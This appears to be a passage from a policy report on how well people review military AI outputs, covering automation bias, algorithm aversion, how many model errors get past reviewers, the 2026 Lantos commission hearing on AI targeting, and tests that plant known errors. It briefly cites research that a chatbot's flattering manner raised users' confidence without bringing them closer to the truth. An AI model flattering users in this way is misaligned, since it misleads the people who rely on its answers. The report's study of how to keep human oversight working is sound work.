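The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. It reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice, and describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The totals do not match that description. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round used AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds. With two possible answers and advice that was right half the time, the AI should have contradicted the cadet in about 262 of them, but the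 paper counts 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, and to count cadets who kept a right answer as having rejected right advice. If so, the 45% greatly overstates aversion. The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice is more reliable, because the adjusted estimates use only the rounds with wrong advice.

Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of military training. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets may also have tried harder because the task was military. The experiment tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed when the AI had failed to raise an alarm. Noticing such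 failures could matter more for intelligence summaries, where the worst error may be an omission.

### People checking language models

Human review is harder to study for a language model's report than for a picture of an aircraft, because a report contains many claims and may be partly right. Washington Technology describes research from early 2026 on users of language models in general. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people spent less and less time examining a model's answers and relied on those answers even when they knew them to be wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that the flattering manner of a popular chatbot affected people much as one-sided evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

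No published experiment appears to have had officers or intelligence analysts check a language model's reports against the sources. A trained analyst with the documents open might do much better than an ordinary user, or worse if tired and pressed for time by a commander. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI reveal little about how people use it under time pressure and within a chain of command. It adds that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference.

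Some staff no longer have a choice about using the models. The official whose subordinates must run every product through AI acknowledged to Vincent that the technology is "not perfect". The rule could improve or weaken checking, depending on whether the officer or the model writes the first draft. An officer who writes a draft and then asks a model to look for gaps can judge its suggestions against a view already formed, but one who starts from the model's draft may never form an independent view. The rule as quoted allows either approach, and the official did not mention requiring a person to check the result against its sources.

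### Staffs that think alike

A second reader helps most when they would not make the same mistake as the first. A 2026 paper co-written by Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that widespread use of language models makes people's writing and thinking more alike. According to Washington Technology, which attributes the paper to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the models reinforce dominant styles and push aside "alternative voices and reasoning strategies".

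Dehghani warns that when a model rewrites everyone's intelligence reports, readers lose the clues about authorship that they need to judge how much weight a report deserves. For example, a section chief who knows that an analyst is habitually cautious will take that analyst's alarm more seriously. Dehghani also warns that the models' step-by-step style may, over time, discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions.

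The loss matters because commanders count on someone in the room to object. Suppose, as an invented example, that five analysts review a plan and each has a 30% chance of noticing a false assumption. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five begin with the same model's analysis and overlook the same things, the chance could be as low as 30%. A real staff would fall somewhere between these two cases.

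Dehghani infers the warning about analysts from research on users in general, not from measurements of a military staff. Some evidence points the other way. Denzel's planners learned from comparing a model's competing frames, and small groups at the Marine college often talked to one another instead of using the tool. A staff can protect disagreement with little effort by having people write down their own assessments before they see the model's. It could also keep one analyst away from the model altogether.

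### How many errors get through

The number of errors that survive review depends on how often the model is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewers catch:

Errors passed = items × share wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

Nobody has published either share for a military language model, so the figures in this table are illustrative. It shows how many errors would pass for every 1,000 items:

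| Share of items wrong | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 | 5 |

Ten errors in 1,000 travel forms would be a nuisance. Ten in 1,000 targets could kill hundreds of people.

The share of items a model gets wrong and the share of those errors that reviewers catch are unlikely to be independent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong items from 5% to 1%, and the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 40% of them instead of 80%. The errors that get past review would fall from ten to six per 1,000 items, although the model makes only a fifth as many errors, so the upgrade would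 still help, but less than its test scores suggest.

Reviewers can also reject sound items. If they catch 80% of the 50 errors in the middle row but wrongly reject 5% of the 950 sound items, they will throw out 40 errors and about 48 sound items. A commander who sees that most rejections were mistaken may tell the reviewers to be less strict, which would let more errors through.

A headquarters could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the real items and removing them before anyone acts on them. Airport security agencies use software that similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted errors would have to resemble those the model really makes, including omissions, or the test would overstate how many real errors the reviewers catch.

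### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the witnesses mainly argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene. Authenticating a target means confirming that it is what its description claims. The concern covers both software that advises people and weapons that choose targets themselves.

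The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The University of Massachusetts Boston witness, Joe Chapa, co-wrote the study of the Marine college. No Defense Department official testified, so nobody there could say how long reviewers spend on a target.

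The witnesses' argument is sound if the number of targets grows faster than the number of qualified reviewers, but the department has not published either figure. In May, Stanley told another House panel that the department's AI users had quadrupled and its daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold. That is twice as much data per user, though much of it may never need a person's attention. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* raises a similar concern about the Iran campaign, warning that when people and machines work at different paces, the technology may end up driving decisions.

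The hearing's record includes a 2024 article from +972 Magazine about Lavender, an Israeli system that searched data for suspected militants. Critics often cite early reports that officers had only seconds to approve each of its targets. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they say the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, longer reviews would not have fixed the problem, because the reviewers would have been applying a loose standard correctly.

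Defenders of current practice point out that several people check each target. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes analysts who verify the intelligence, lawyers who review the strike and commanders who make the decision. If each of the three checks independently catches half of the errors, only about six out of 50 get through. But a lawyer who judges whether a strike on a barracks is lawful normally relies on the analysts to establish that it is a barracks. If all three checks rely on the same false descriptions, 25 or more of the 50 errors could get through.

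Records may not show how well these checks work. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when pressed about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Unless it can identify which strikes involved AI, it cannot calculate how often its reviewers caught the AI's mistakes.

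### When people do better with a model

People working without AI also make fatal mistakes, sometimes by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In the Army's 2024 comparison, the analysts who beat Maven still got 16% of objects wrong. These cases are strong evidence that people err, but they do not establish that adding a language model would reduce their errors.

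Models might also find things that people miss, since software can search material that an overworked staff would leave unread. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that suggests additional data for a targeting officer to confirm or reject. Confirmed data can then go into the checks for possible harm to civilians. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, told the magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record. This is a better use of a model than having it propose the target, because a false warning wastes a few minutes of an officer's time. So far the support for it is mostly expert opinion and a plausible design. A test would have to count both the protected sites the software found and those it missed, since officers who get no warning may stop looking.

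Training is the most common remedy, and the West Point results are the best evidence for it, but they are only suggestive. The researchers did not assign anyone to training, and cadets' measured background in AI did not predict which of them would follow wrong advice. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than those who knew almost nothing, so a short course, such as an afternoon's introduction to GenAI.mil, might increase officers' trust before they learn where the models fail. The department could test whether training helps by giving a longer course to a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts and then planting the same errors in everyone's work.
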